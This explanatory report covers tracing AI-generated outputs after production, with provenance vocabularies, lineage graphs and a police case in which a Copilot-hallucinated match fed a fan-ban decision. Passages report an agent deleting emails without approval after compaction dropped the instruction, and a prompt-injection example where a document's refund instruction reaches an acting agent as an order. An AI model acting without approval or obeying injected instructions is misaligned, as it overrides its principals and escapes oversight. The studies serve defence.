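# Tracing what happens to AI-generated outputs after an agent produces them

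## What does it mean to trace an AI output after it is made?

AI systems now write reports, code, meeting notes and spreadsheets, and the people who ask for this work pass it on. Tracing an output means finding out where it went and what people or other software did with it.

AI agents produce much of this output. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide with contributors from the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, defines an agent as a system that pursues goals autonomously. An agent uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and works in a loop, deciding each next step itself. A chatbot, by contrast, mostly answers requests in a conversation. An artefact is a work product that an agent leaves behind, such as a report, a piece of code, a note or an image. Downstream use is anything that happens to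 the artefact afterwards, from a colleague's quick read to a company's decision to train another model on it.

An invented example shows how quickly ordinary uses of an output can add up. A manufacturer's purchasing department asks an agent to compare suppliers, and the agent writes a report (A). The report gives one supplier's on-time delivery rate as 97 per cent, when the true rate is 79 per cent. A manager pastes part of the report, including the wrong figure, into a paper for the board (B). A spreadsheet (C) imports the figure and feeds a forecast of stock levels (E). A second agent, working for another team, writes a summary of the report (D), and someone pastes the summary into an email (F). The company signs a contract with the supplier (G) based on that email.

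### Backward and forward

Backward tracing means starting from an artefact or a harm and looking for what produced it. If the deliveries start to arrive late and the company wants to know why it signed the contract, an investigator can work back from the contract to the email, the summary, the report, and finally the page where the agent misread a number.

Now suppose that someone spots the wrong figure in the report before any delivery is late. They then need to find everything that has used the figure, from B to G, and everyone who has acted on it. This is forward tracing. It is harder than backward tracing because a finished report's history is fixed, but new uses of it can keep appearing. A list of uses that is complete on Monday may be incomplete by Tuesday.

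The records that agents leave are usually called logs. Dubois and colleagues use the term for any record that comes from using an AI system: the user's instructions, the model's responses and any visible reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and details such as times and error codes. For report A, the log would hold the purchasing department's request, the files the agent opened, and the text it wrote. That may well be enough to find the misread number. The log would contain nothing about the board paper, because the manager wrote that after the agent had finished.

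A log covers slightly more when the agent passes an output on itself, for instance by sending an email. But *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history may show that a message went out without showing which request authorised the recipient or who can retract the message.

Research on agent logs mostly stops at the agent's final answer. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and compares logging methods on ten points. Three concern where in the run the recording happens, five concern what it captures (inputs and results, for example, or the permissions behind an action), and two concern the technique. None covers what happens to the output afterward. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent trace as items that a run generates or consumes, and its list of these ends with actions and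 final responses. In benchmark testing, the subject of *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), the last items are the agent's submission and its grade. Stopping there is sensible when the submission has no purpose beyond the test, but in an office, downstream use begins with the final answer.

Wang, Sun and colleagues conclude that evidence a system fails to capture during a run cannot be faithfully recovered afterwards. The same must be true of a paste or a phone call that no system captured.

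Forward tracing works where one system records both the agent and the steps that follow. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) argue in *PROV-AGENT* that software for running agents typically keeps prompts and responses apart from the rest of a workflow, which hides their downstream impact. Their test case imitates a metal 3D-printing process under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors collect data on each printed layer, a physics model scores the options for the next one, and an agent picks among them. Each choice affects the next, so one bad decision can spoil many layers. Because a single database holds all the steps, a researcher who finds a faulty decision can trace it back to the prompt and sensor data behind it, and forward to the later results it affected. The manufacturer in the invented example has no such database for its report, which passes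 through a word processor, a spreadsheet, a second agent and a mail server.

### The stages of an artefact's life

Most of what can happen to an artefact falls into six stages. The records that might survive differ a good deal from stage to stage.

| Stage | What happens | In the invented example | Where a record might survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | An agent makes the artefact | The agent writes report A | The agent's log |
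| Handover | The artefact passes to another person or system | The manager receives A | Email or file-sharing records |
| Alteration | Someone cuts, edits, converts or summarises it | Part of A goes into board paper B; the second agent turns A into summary D | Version histories, or the second agent's log |
| Reliance | Someone takes it as a reason to believe or do something | A director reads email F and approves the deal | Minutes, if anyone wrote the reason down |
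| Effect | Something changes in the world | The company signs contract G and deliveries arrive late | Contract and delivery records, which need not mention A |
| Storage or reuse | The artefact stays available and enters new work | A sits in a shared folder, where the next agent finds it | Storage and search records |

These stages follow only a loose order. A report can sit in storage for a year before anyone reads it, and each alteration produces a new artefact that goes through its own stages. Reliance is the stage most likely to leave no record. For example, a board member who reads "97 per cent" and stops worrying about the supplier has relied on the figure without changing any file.

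### Copies, derivations and reliance

Asking where an AI-generated report went can mean asking where its copies are, what people or software derived from it, or who relied on it. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

A nightly backup of report A is a copy, but if nobody opens it, nothing derives from it and nobody relies on it. By contrast, the numbers in stock forecast E depend on the report's figure, although the forecast contains none of the report's sentences and may not display the figure. A director who reads A on a colleague's screen and then cancels a planned inspection of the supplier has relied on the report without making a copy or a new document.

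The distinction matters because each answer supports a different remedy. A company that knows where the copies are can delete or replace them, but deletion leaves the forecast wrong. To correct the forecast, it has to know what derives from the report. To reopen the contract, it has to know that somebody signed because of the email, which a search of its files may not reveal.

To say that someone relied on an output is also to say that it influenced what they did. Wang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish what influences an outcome from the evidence that supports it, since a tool's output can sway an agent's decision without justifying it. They note that to establish influence in an agent's run, an analyst generally has to do something like repeat the run without the item and see whether the result changes. An analyst can't rerun a human decision, such as one made in a board meeting, so the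 evidence that people relied on an output is mostly what they wrote at the time or what they say later.

### A vocabulary for origins: W3C PROV

Provenance is the record of where something came from and what happened to it. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general vocabulary for such records. Both Souza's group and the *Agent Traces to Trust* survey build on it. PROV describes three basic kinds of thing.

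- An **entity** is a thing with some fixed features: a file, a chart, a printed book, even an idea. Reports A to G are all entities, and a revised version of A would be a new one.
- An **activity** is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as writing, pasting or calculating.
- An **agent** is whatever bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

The third term, "agent", is broader in PROV than in the rest of this report, where it means an AI system. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), which defines the vocabulary, gives people, organisations and running software as the common types of agent, so the manager and the manufacturer are both agents in PROV's sense. PROV can also record that one agent acted on behalf of another, as an employee does for a company, but such a record doesn't specify how much responsibility each bears.

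Three relations do most of the work. An activity *used* an entity. An entity *wasGeneratedBy* an activity. An entity *wasDerivedFrom* another entity when its existence or content is at least partly due to that other one. So the activity of drafting the board paper used report A, board paper B wasGeneratedBy that drafting, and B wasDerivedFrom A. With an arrow for "wasDerivedFrom", the whole example comes to three short lines:

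- B → A
- E → C → A
- G → F → D → A

The arrows point from later things to earlier ones and have past-tense names because W3C designed PROV to describe what has already happened. Backward tracing follows the arrows and forward tracing goes against them, but a query can do either equally easily if all six links are in one database.

A derivation link takes judgement, however, because an activity may use one entity and generate another without the second deriving from the first. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, so the painter used the paint but the picture does not derive from it. PROV requires the first entity to have had some influence on the second, but does not specify how to establish that influence. In the supplier example, the link from B to A is clear because the text matches. The link from G to F is weaker because the contract may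 not repeat a word of the email, so someone has to judge whether the email influenced it.

The larger difficulty is that different parties hold the links. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives an invented example in which a newspaper article includes a chart of crime figures and a blogger, Betty, suspects a mistake. She traces the chart back to a government agency's dataset and finds that data from one postal area is missing. The agency corrects the dataset, and the chart-maker draws a new chart. But Betty had quoted the article on her blog before she noticed the problem, and the link from her quotation to the article is in the blog's own provenance record. The agency could learn about the quotation only by finding that record and combining it with its own.

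A March 2013 W3C draft of *PROV-AQ* included the term "forward provenance" for provenance describing how a resource is used after its creation. The final version a month later (Moreau, Hartig and colleagues, 2013) no longer lists the term but keeps a mechanism for it, the "pingback". A publisher attaches a return address to a web resource. Someone who later makes something new from the resource can send that address a list of links to their own provenance records. The publisher may store the links, publish them or ignore them.

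The design is neat, but it depends on goodwill. Moreau and colleagues write that answering such questions "requires some cooperation among the parties who use a resource". The user has to keep a provenance record and then choose to report it. A return address open to anyone also attracts spam, a problem for which they had "no easy solutions".

### Hashes, signatures and custody

A provenance record that names report A is useful only if people can tell which file that is and whether anyone has changed it. Two technical tools help with this.

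A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Identical files give the same code, and changing a single character in practice always gives a different one. The manufacturer could compute the hash of A and search its drives for exact copies. The search would miss the board paper, because a document that contains part of A has an unrelated hash.

A digital signature also links a file to a signer. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key vouched for the file and that it has not changed since. Neither tool shows whether the contents are true. If the purchasing department had signed report A, the signature would have made later changes to the wrong figure detectable, just like changes to the right ones.

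A chain of custody, a term familiar from the handling of physical evidence, is an unbroken record of who held an item, when, and what they did to it. Each time the item passes to a new holder, someone adds an entry, called a handover record. For report A, the first entry would be easy because the file system records when the agent saved the report and when the manager opened it. The next entry should state that the manager copied two paragraphs into a board paper on Tuesday afternoon. In most offices nobody writes that down, so the chain ends with the manager opening the report.

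A trace also needs a way to reveal whether the people who keep it have altered its entries. Wang, Zhang and colleagues reviewed published descriptions of systems that record agents' runs and found no mention of signatures or any other protection that would reveal later tampering. Without such protection, a trace is only as trustworthy as whoever holds it, which in the supplier example is the department that commissioned the faulty report.

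## Why does it matter where an output goes?

The supplier report is an invented example, but something similar happened in an English police force in 2025. An AI tool gave details of a football match that never took place. Police staff put the match in a plan, then a briefing, and then a document about whether visiting fans could attend a real match. When MPs asked where the mistake came from, the chief constable gave them two wrong explanations.

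### The match that never took place

The real match, on 6 November 2025, was between the Birmingham club Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. Birmingham City Council had the final say on whether away fans could attend, because it issued the safety certificate. It took advice from a Safety Advisory Group, which relied heavily on the police. On 16 October the group decided that Maccabi fans should not attend. Such bans are rare in Britain, and the Prime Minister called this one wrong. The Home Affairs Committee, a committee of MPs, opened an inquiry and published its findings in February 2026 as *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*.

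West Midlands Police had real reasons to worry, since it expected protests and had intelligence about calls in some local communities to "arm themselves". It still planned at first to host the visitors. MPs found that the "tipping point" was the force's view of disorder in Amsterdam a year earlier, when Maccabi played the Dutch club Ajax. That view was partly wrong, and some of the errors came from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Staff used Copilot as a search tool, not as an agent, but its answers then went through the same stages as an agent's report.

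Craig Guildford, the chief constable at the time, eventually gave MPs the dates for the invented match. According to Guildford (2026), the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. Copilot falsely gave a match against West Ham United in London in November 2023.

| Date | Where the invented match appeared | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2025 | Copilot's answer, which went to the silver commander (in charge of tactics) the same day | Email |
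| After 5 September | The silver commander's plan | The plan |
| 17 September | A briefing to the first meeting of the gold commander (in charge of strategy) | Meeting recordings and papers |
| 23 October | A document for the advisory group | The document, which someone leaked to the press |

The false claims about Amsterdam are harder to trace. On 1 October a West Midlands officer spoke to Dutch police commanders by video. He took notes by hand, turned them into an email eight days later and did not keep the originals. On 9 October the chair of the advisory group asked the police for a "slightly more clear rationale" for excluding away fans. The gold commander replied the next day that "people were thrown into the river" and that the disorder was "targeted towards Muslim communities". MPs concluded that an AI search had supplied some of the letter's questionable information, but did not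 specify which parts.

The national police inspectorate also investigated, and Cooke (2026) reported its findings to the Home Secretary in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*. Dutch police told the inspectors that one person had gone into the water, a Maccabi supporter whom members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown into a canal.

The group received a letter with AI-derived claims six days before it decided on the ban. It received the document with the invented match a week after the decision, so it can't have relied on that match when deciding. The police commanders, however, had known about the match since September. Cooke found that the spoken police briefing on 16 October repeated none of the errors in either document, but he added that the errors "would of course have been in the gold and silver commanders’ minds" when the commanders chose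 what to recommend.

The invented match probably had little effect on that choice. It came with no allegation of violence, and the force was still planning to host the fans when those at the gold meeting heard about it. The claims about Amsterdam are more likely to have mattered, since the force changed its mind because of Amsterdam. But no published record shows which of those claims came from Copilot and which came from what the officer heard, or thought he heard, from the Dutch.

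Official accounts disagree on the order of events. The committee's chair, Dame Karen Bradley, told the House of Commons that the invented match was "cited as one of the reasons" for the ban (reprinted as Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, 2026). The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates the police, wrote in August 2026 that the document of late October "underpinned the decision", but Cooke's dates put the decision before that document. The IOPC's wording may reflect the fact that the group met again on 24 October to reconsider the matter with the new document.

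### Two wrong explanations

The mistake became public on 1 December, when Lord Mann, the government's independent adviser on antisemitism, told MPs that West Ham had played the Greek club Olympiacos on the day in question. According to UK Parliament's transcript, Guildford agreed that the reference was wrong and blamed "social media scraping". When an MP suggested that the force had done an AI search, Guildford replied, "No, not at all", and added that the error had "no material impact" on the document.

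Guildford returned on 6 January with a different explanation. He said an officer had found nothing in the national football policing system and had "basically googled" the last fixture. "We do not use AI", he told MPs, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Meanwhile, another member of the force had told the inspectors that the match was "an AI hallucination" from Copilot. Guildford wrote that he learned of this on 9 January, and he corrected his evidence three days later.

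MPs accepted that Guildford had not misled them on purpose. They had seen evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff had not at first told him about it. Bradley said the force was at the time still considering whether to allow AI. But people inside the force had disclosed the Copilot use by 6 January, and the committee criticised Guildford for not finding out.

The force had an email, a plan and a meeting that could have led from the invented match back to the Copilot search, but nobody appears to have connected them until the inspectorate asked for evidence. Cooke could not establish what the Dutch police had said, because nobody had recorded the meeting with them, accounts of it differed and the notes no longer existed. A rule about keeping records would have helped with the Dutch conversation but might have made no difference to Guildford's evidence, since the links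 to the search already existed.

### What a trace would have been for

The errors did not all have the same cause, and a trace would have helped people identify each one. The October document also said that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a different match, in Paris. Guildford described the 5,000 as a "professional assumption" by the silver commander about several days of policing. In both accounts, the figure came from a person. Once people know that an AI tool produced one error in a document, they may blame the tool for the rest, and only a record of where each claim came from can prevent that.

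A trace also shows who needs a correction, and by January many people did. The advisory group had the letter and the document, and newspaper readers had seen parts of the leak. One officer told the inspectors that the force had based its main media messages on the October document. Senior officers had repeated claims about Amsterdam to MPs. The police and crime commissioner, an elected official who oversees the force, had reviewed its information on Amsterdam and raised no concerns about it in his November letter to the committee. Guildford's apology to MPs corrected the public record, but it could not ensure that everyone who had relied on the false claims would hear about it.

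People who lose out from a decision can challenge it properly only if they know what it was based on. Before the match, Maccabi supporters had no way to know that part of the police's letter was based on an AI search. Guildford confirmed Copilot's role more than two months after the match. A trace would not have answered every complaint, because many Jewish residents of Birmingham felt let down by the ban itself and by the force's failure to consult them beforehand.

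Tracing an error's path also shows which checks it got past. After Guildford retired, the force stopped using Copilot "until further notice", The JC reported. That removes the first step in the path but leaves the others. Cooke was concerned that some material in the October document had bypassed the force's dedicated intelligence structure, but using that structure for everything might not have stopped the invented match, which came from the force's own intelligence manager. The path suggests that the claim passed through a plan and a senior meeting without anyone checking it against a list of fixtures.

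### Many hands and short sight

The difficulty of assigning responsibility in a case like this is much older than AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

The ban fits this description closely. The council was formally responsible for the decision, but MPs found that the police were its main driver. The police and crime commissioner wrote that "accountability and liability" lay with the advisory group. According to Vaz's *Valerie Questions Home Secretary Statement on West Midlands Police*, an MP asked the Home Secretary which officer had signed off the decision, and the Home Secretary replied that the chief constable had made the final decision on the police's recommendation. The chief constable,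 Guildford, had relied on what his officers told him. The assistant chief constable who gave evidence beside him had taken over as gold commander on 17 October, the day after the ban.

Thompson rejected the two usual approaches, which are to hold the person at the top responsible for everything or to hold the whole organisation responsible and no one in particular. He argued for judging each official separately, by asking whether their acts or omissions contributed to the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. These tests are fairer, but they require much more information. To apply them to the ban, someone has to know who ran the search, who received the answer, and whether each recipient knew that it came from an AI tool.

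Tracing an output is harder when it passes between organisations. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes AI systems as products of supply chains. One company may supply a model, another may build a service on it, and a third may use the service to make decisions about people, with data flowing between them. Each company can see the ones it deals with directly, but often little beyond them. The paper calls this limit the "accountability horizon".

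The advisory group could see the police's letter but not the Copilot search behind it. Microsoft supplied Copilot, but a software company ordinarily cannot see a letter that a customer writes after closing the program. West Midlands Police was therefore probably the only party that could connect the AI search to the advice. Organisations that use AI in their own work are often in this position. The supplier cannot see what the organisation does with an output, and the people it advises cannot see where its claims come from, so if the organisation keeps no record, there may not be one.

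Singh and Cobbe, with Chris Norval, had earlier proposed a kind of record for such cases in *Decision Provenance* (2019), which argues for applying provenance methods to decisions as well as to data. The record covers what went into a decision, the decision itself, and its "flow-on effects", the later decisions and actions it fed. These effects matter because one organisation's output is often another's input. The police force's process ended with a recommendation, which was then the starting point for the advisory group's process.

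For the letter of 10 October, such a record would list the Dutch conversation, the AI search and any official reports as inputs, and link each claim to its source. It would also link the letter to the group's decision to advise Aston Villa to give Maccabi no tickets, and to the force's public statements. An investigator could then trace forward from the Copilot answer or backward from the ban. Singh, Cobbe and Norval expected records like this to help with audits and oversight, and to help people affected by a decision.

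But their proposal is mainly about data moving between computer systems, and many of the important steps in Birmingham were conversations, which leave a record only if someone writes them down. The officer who spoke to the Dutch briefed the silver commander verbally that day and the gold commander the next morning. The police also briefed the advisory group verbally on 7 and 16 October.

### Is a signature enough?

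One objection is that tracing is unnecessary because whoever signs a document should answer for it. A police commander signed the letter of 10 October, so on this view he is responsible for its errors, whether they came from Copilot, a search engine or a colleague. This rule is easy to apply, and people know in advance who has to do the checking. Tracing might even weaken it by letting a careless signatory blame an AI tool.

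Much of the case supports this view, because ordinary checking would have caught the errors without any record of their origin. Bradley pointed out that one phone call to London's Metropolitan Police would have exposed the invented match. West Midlands Police also had official Dutch reports that contradicted the claim about the river. MPs blamed the force for failing to do "basic due diligence" on its information in general, and the AI-generated part was only one example. A trace also does not detect falsehoods by itself. Perfect records would have noted the source of the invented match, but it would still have passed from the email to the plan and the document.

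Such a note could still have prompted someone to check. The chair of the advisory group had asked for a clearer rationale, and would presumably have read the reply differently if some of its claims had been labelled "from an AI search". A commander's signature discourages checking because it lends his authority to every sentence in a letter, including any he copied from a source he would not have trusted if he had known what it was.

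The rule also doesn't specify whose signature counts. The gold commander wrote the letter, the silver commander prepared the later document with approval from the top of the force, and the chair of the advisory group wrote to Aston Villa. Each could reasonably say that he had relied on someone else's work. There is a good case for a strict rule that holds each of them responsible for his own document, but it would not cover spoken briefings or the person who ran the search, who may have signed nothing.

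Even a signatory who accepts all the blame may not be able to put things right. He needs to know who received a false claim to correct it, and where it came from to explain it. Guildford accepted that he had to answer for his force's document and apologised for the error, but he still gave Parliament two false explanations because he had not traced the claim. The committee blamed him for a lack of "professional curiosity", in effect treating tracing as part of his job. Responsibility for a document therefore includes tracing, since a person cannot properly answer for it without finding out how its contents got there.

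The IOPC, which is running the official investigation, has also looked beyond signatures. By late August 2026 it had told five people that it was investigating their conduct, including Guildford, over his alleged oversight of the October document, and a senior officer who took the lead in compiling it. A staff member is also under investigation for allegedly taking inaccurate information from AI searches and doing nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC had made no findings, and stressed that disciplinary proceedings might not follow. Its allegations differ according to what each person did and what they should have checked, much as Thompson recommended. To get that far, investigators had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence over seven months, including emails, messages and minutes of meetings.

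## How can an output be followed inside one organisation's systems?

Investigators in Birmingham had to reconstruct each claim's path afterwards. An organisation that controls every system an output passes through can instead have its software record the path as it happens. This record is usually a lineage graph, a network in which each link connects an item to one of its sources. If the graph is complete, an ordinary database query can trace an output forward. Most of the difficulty is in recording the links.

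### Building the graph

Tracing starts when the agent saves supplier report A and the software gives it an identifier, such as a long random number, which it stores with the file's hash. The identifier stays the same if someone renames or moves the report. When the hash changes, the software registers a new version and links it to the old one. Without versions, nobody could tell whether the board paper used the report before or after someone corrected the 97 per cent figure.

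The software then records who or what opened each item, when, and what they saved afterwards. For an agent, this information can come from the agent's own log or from the computer's operating system, and the two can disagree. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, point out that an agent may issue a command that never runs, while a program it starts may open files that don't appear in the agent's log. Their system keeps both records and can link a command to a process on the machine, but only if exactly one process fits. If several fit, it leaves the link out, because blaming the wrong agent can do more damage than leaving a gap. In their tests, this rule could still pick the wrong process when the right one was missing from the record.

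Close observation also slows jobs down. Wong and Chen's recorder made three test jobs take 62 to 409 per cent longer. Recording only the main steps of a workflow can take much less computing power. The processing parts of *HyProv* (2025), a system for scientific computing, used an average of 0.06 processor cores on its heaviest test. The two measurements aren't directly comparable, but an office would probably start by recording only the main steps.

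Next, the software links each new item to its sources. Reads and writes alone aren't enough to establish these links, since an agent may open twelve files and use only one. *Cordon* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions before they take effect, counts an item as linked to another if it was "computed from, summarized from, decoded from, or otherwise influenced by" it. In its example, an agent summarises a log that contains a secret and prepares to post the summary in a team chat. The summary remains linked to the log even if the secret no longer appears word for word.

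Finally, the identifier has to travel with the item. If the second agent picks up report A from a queue, where one program leaves work for another, the message in the queue must contain A's identifier as well as its text. Web software already has a standard header, "traceparent", that shows which request a message belongs to. According to *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), the shared conventions for recording agents' steps rely on this header but are still under development. The header also has to be passed along through two newer protocols: MCP, which agents use to reach tools and data, and A2A, which they use to reach each other. Since the header identifies a request and not a report, a company would have to send the report's identifier alongside it.

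Even experienced companies lose labels. Dang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Backstitch* that at TikTok, 673 of 1,133 services (small programs that each do one job) had at least one point where work continued without its label. Ordinary software tests don't catch this, because the work still gets done.

Some work has several origins and some has none, so copying the label everywhere would not solve the problem. Of 1,088 suspicious calls inspected, 53 per cent were unrelated to a user's request or deliberately separate from it, and only 16 per cent had lost their label. An AI system reran the work to tell these cases apart, then repaired the code. This helped to cut the rate of breaks from 20 to under 9 per cent in 112 days, but the remaining breaks would still leave holes in a lineage graph.

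### The forward query

With these records in place, the supplier example needs six links.

| New item | Link | What would create the link |
|---|---|---|
| Board paper B | B → A | The word processor records a paste from A |
| Spreadsheet C | C → A | The spreadsheet records the import |
| Summary D | D → A | The second agent's log shows that it summarised A |
| Forecast E | E → C | The forecasting software records its input |
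| Email F | F → D | The mail program records a paste from D |
| Contract G | G → F | The buyer names F as a reason for signing |

A forward query reads these links in reverse. It first finds every item with a link to report A, which gives B, C and D. It then finds every item with a link to any of those, which gives E and F. The third round finds G and the fourth finds nothing, so the query stops with six descendants of A.

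Now suppose the mail program did not record the paste from D into F. The second round finds only E, and the third finds nothing. The query returns B, C, D and E, with no sign that the list is incomplete. The missing items include the contract, which the company most needs to find. The link from G to F is still in the database, but no query that starts from A can reach it.

A few missing links can therefore make a query miss many descendants, and the risk of missing one grows with the length of the chain leading to it. If each link in the example had a 90 per cent chance of being recorded, independently of the others, the query would find the contract 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and all six descendants only 53 per cent of the time.

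Looking for items with no recorded source is a partial check. It would flag Email F, and someone could then ask its author where the text came from. But most emails have no source to record because a person wrote them, so many of the flagged emails would be false alarms, as at TikTok.

### PROV-AGENT

PROV can record that an agent wrote report A, but it has no specific terms for the prompts and model calls that led to it. Souza and colleagues add them in PROV-AGENT, which makes an AI agent a subtype of PROV's "agent". Each tool use and each language model call is an activity, and a model call uses a prompt and generates a response. An existing PROV relation, *wasInformedBy*, connects a tool use to the model calls that informed it. Prompts and responses are entities, like sensor readings, so the same query can trace all of them.

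A programmer captures all this by adding one line of code, called a decorator, above each of the agent's tools. Whenever a tool runs, the group's open-source software, Flowcept, stores the tool's inputs and outputs. A wrapper around the language model saves each prompt and response, along with the model's name and settings. Flowcept gathers the records from different machines into one database. This takes the programmer little work, but Flowcept doesn't record the use of tools that nobody has connected to it, or a person copying a result by hand.

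In the 3D-printing demonstration, the agent uses OpenAI's GPT-4o and considers its previous decision at each layer. To trace what followed from the decision on layer 2, a query finds the tool run that used it, then the decision that run generated, and so on to the last layer. Because each decision feeds into the next, the query returns every later decision, and there may be thousands in a typical print. Some of them might have been the same without the decision on layer 2, but the graph doesn't show which.

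The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was unfinished, so the group ran its example queries on a workflow that imitates the process. The paper describes five kinds of query and the paths they follow. It doesn't report how much the recording slowed the work, what share of steps was captured or how often the answers were right. The demonstration is good evidence that one graph can hold an agent's decisions and their consequences, but it doesn't show how many links would be missing in daily use.

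*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang et al.) reviews 71 works on tracing what agents do. Some test whether an answer's sources support it, and others test whether software can find the step where a run went wrong. None of the benchmarks it catalogues tests a complete chain of provenance.

### Whole files or single sentences?

A forward query can only be as precise as the links it follows. Suppose a colleague took only the supplier's address from report A, for a contact list. If the graph links whole files, a search for everything affected by the wrong delivery rate will also return the contact list, and perhaps hundreds of other unaffected documents. In the extreme case, software records each step as having used everything before it, whether or not it did. Zhao (2026) found in *GRADE* that a graph built this way mostly reflects the length of the agent's run.

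Large companies often accept coarse links because they have so much to track. Meta's lineage system covers billions of items and records which process produced a table, but not what happened to the data inside that process, according to *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (2026). Programmers can trace code line by line, but for reports and emails the finest practical unit is probably the sentence.

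Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *LMLineage*, built a system at Lenovo that links each sentence of an agent's answer to the material the agent had in front of it, such as web pages, tool results and the user's request. It runs beside the agent and needs no access to the inside of the model. For each sentence, it works as follows:

1. It searches every source document for the stretch of words closest in meaning. To compare meanings, it uses embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for words or passages with similar meanings.
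2. It compares the sentence with the best stretch from each document and credits the document with the highest similarity.
3. It uses the similarity as a confidence score. At 0.72, it credits 72 per cent of the sentence to the document and the other 28 per cent to the model's own knowledge.

These percentages look like shares of influence, but they only measure how alike two pieces of text are.

The group tested the system on ten Chinese questions that three models answered using web pages. It identified the right type of source (the user's request, the web or the model itself) for 66 to 79 per cent of sentences. When the group combined the same cases into longer conversations, this fell to between 55 and 63 per cent. Comparing each sentence with every sentence in the sources did worse, at 41 to 57 per cent, and took about 17 times as long. A web page may contain thousands of sentences and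 a user's request only two or three, so some sentence on the page is likely to look similar by chance.

Methods that compare words rather than meanings missed nearly all of the 71 sentences in the main test set. The models had rephrased what they read, so the similarity scores fell below the usual thresholds for plagiarism or near-duplicates.

These results are modest, and the task, naming a type of source, was fairly easy. Finding the right passage is much harder, and the group gives no accuracy figure for it. The test set is small and entirely in Chinese, and a language model helped to label it. The method can also be slow. On a live system without a graphics processor, the typical job took 9 seconds, but one with 70 sentences and 41 documents took 168 seconds.

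Both levels are useful in the supplier example. If summary D contains the claim that the supplier "almost always delivers on time", a search for "97 per cent" will miss it, while a comparison of meanings might find it. But no comparison of text will find the stock forecast, which shares no sentences with the report and can be traced only through the record of the import. A company could therefore use file-level links to list everything that might be affected, and sentence-level matching to decide what to check first. Dropping items from the list because their text doesn't match would be a mistake.

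### When an agent condenses its own history

An agent's context is the text its model can take into account at one time. When the context fills up, the software usually has the model summarise the work so far, discards the rest and continues from the summary. This is called compaction, and it may happen more than a dozen times during a long job.

In a lineage graph, the summary is a new item derived from everything before it, and LMLineage displays it as a separate point on the timeline. This is accurate but not very informative, because a sentence the agent writes afterwards links to the summary, and through it to the whole earlier history, unless the software also kept the links for each sentence of the summary.

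The summary may also leave out information that affects what the agent does next. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. In a larger set of tests using several compaction methods, only 17 per cent of such instructions remained on average.

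Those tests used mostly smaller models, but stronger ones lose instructions too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave leading models a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. The agents mostly maintained their scores because they could reread their own files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. Saving the full history to disk before each summary did not improve the agents' work, but it would let an investigator see what information an agent had before the summary removed it.

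A warning attached to a claim can be lost when the claim passes from one step to the next. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 100 invented claims, each repeated on several web pages but traceable to one weak source, such as an anonymous guess on a forum. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognised the weakness in 97 cases. When only its written summary was passed to the next step, 76 of the answers presented the claim as established. That number fell to 3 when GPT-4o's own label was passed on as well, so a short label in a fixed field was far more reliable in this test than a caveat in prose.

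### Recording where an instruction came from

The same loss can happen to instructions. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how a later program may read a sentence correctly but can no longer determine whether it was an authorised rule, a user's preference or just text from a document. This matters a great deal when an agent can spend money, because it could mistake text from a document for an authorised rule.

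*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a handover record for each point where one agent passes work to another. In its invented example, an Indian government office handles complaints with a chain of three agents. An attachment to one complaint contains an instruction to refund 5,000 rupees. The instruction passes through two summaries, and by the time it reaches the agent that carries out actions, it looks like an order from another agent.

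The record for that last handover contains:

- the task, the sending agent and the receiving agent;
- the powers that the sender asked for on the receiver's behalf, and those the system granted;
- the source of the instruction, here "retrieved_content", meaning a document and not a person in charge;
- a time limit of 900 seconds and a budget.

The sending agent had no permission to make payments, so it could not pass that permission on, and the record shows that the system removed the permission from the request. An investigator can see from one entry that somebody or something tried to get a refund, and that the idea came from a document. Neither MCP nor A2A carries this information, so an organisation has to add it to the messages itself.

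However, the sample code copies the source from the sending agent's request, and if that field is empty, it enters "principal", the person in charge. This gives a missing label the most trusted value, so "unknown" would be a safer default. Even when the field is filled in, it may be only the sending agent's own account. *From Agent Traces to Trust* calls such a link "declared" and ranks it below links that the system records itself or that someone works out afterwards. A sounder design would have the software attach the label when a document first enters the system and prevent agents from changing it. The record would also need protection against later tampering by people.

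### Does a link show a cause?

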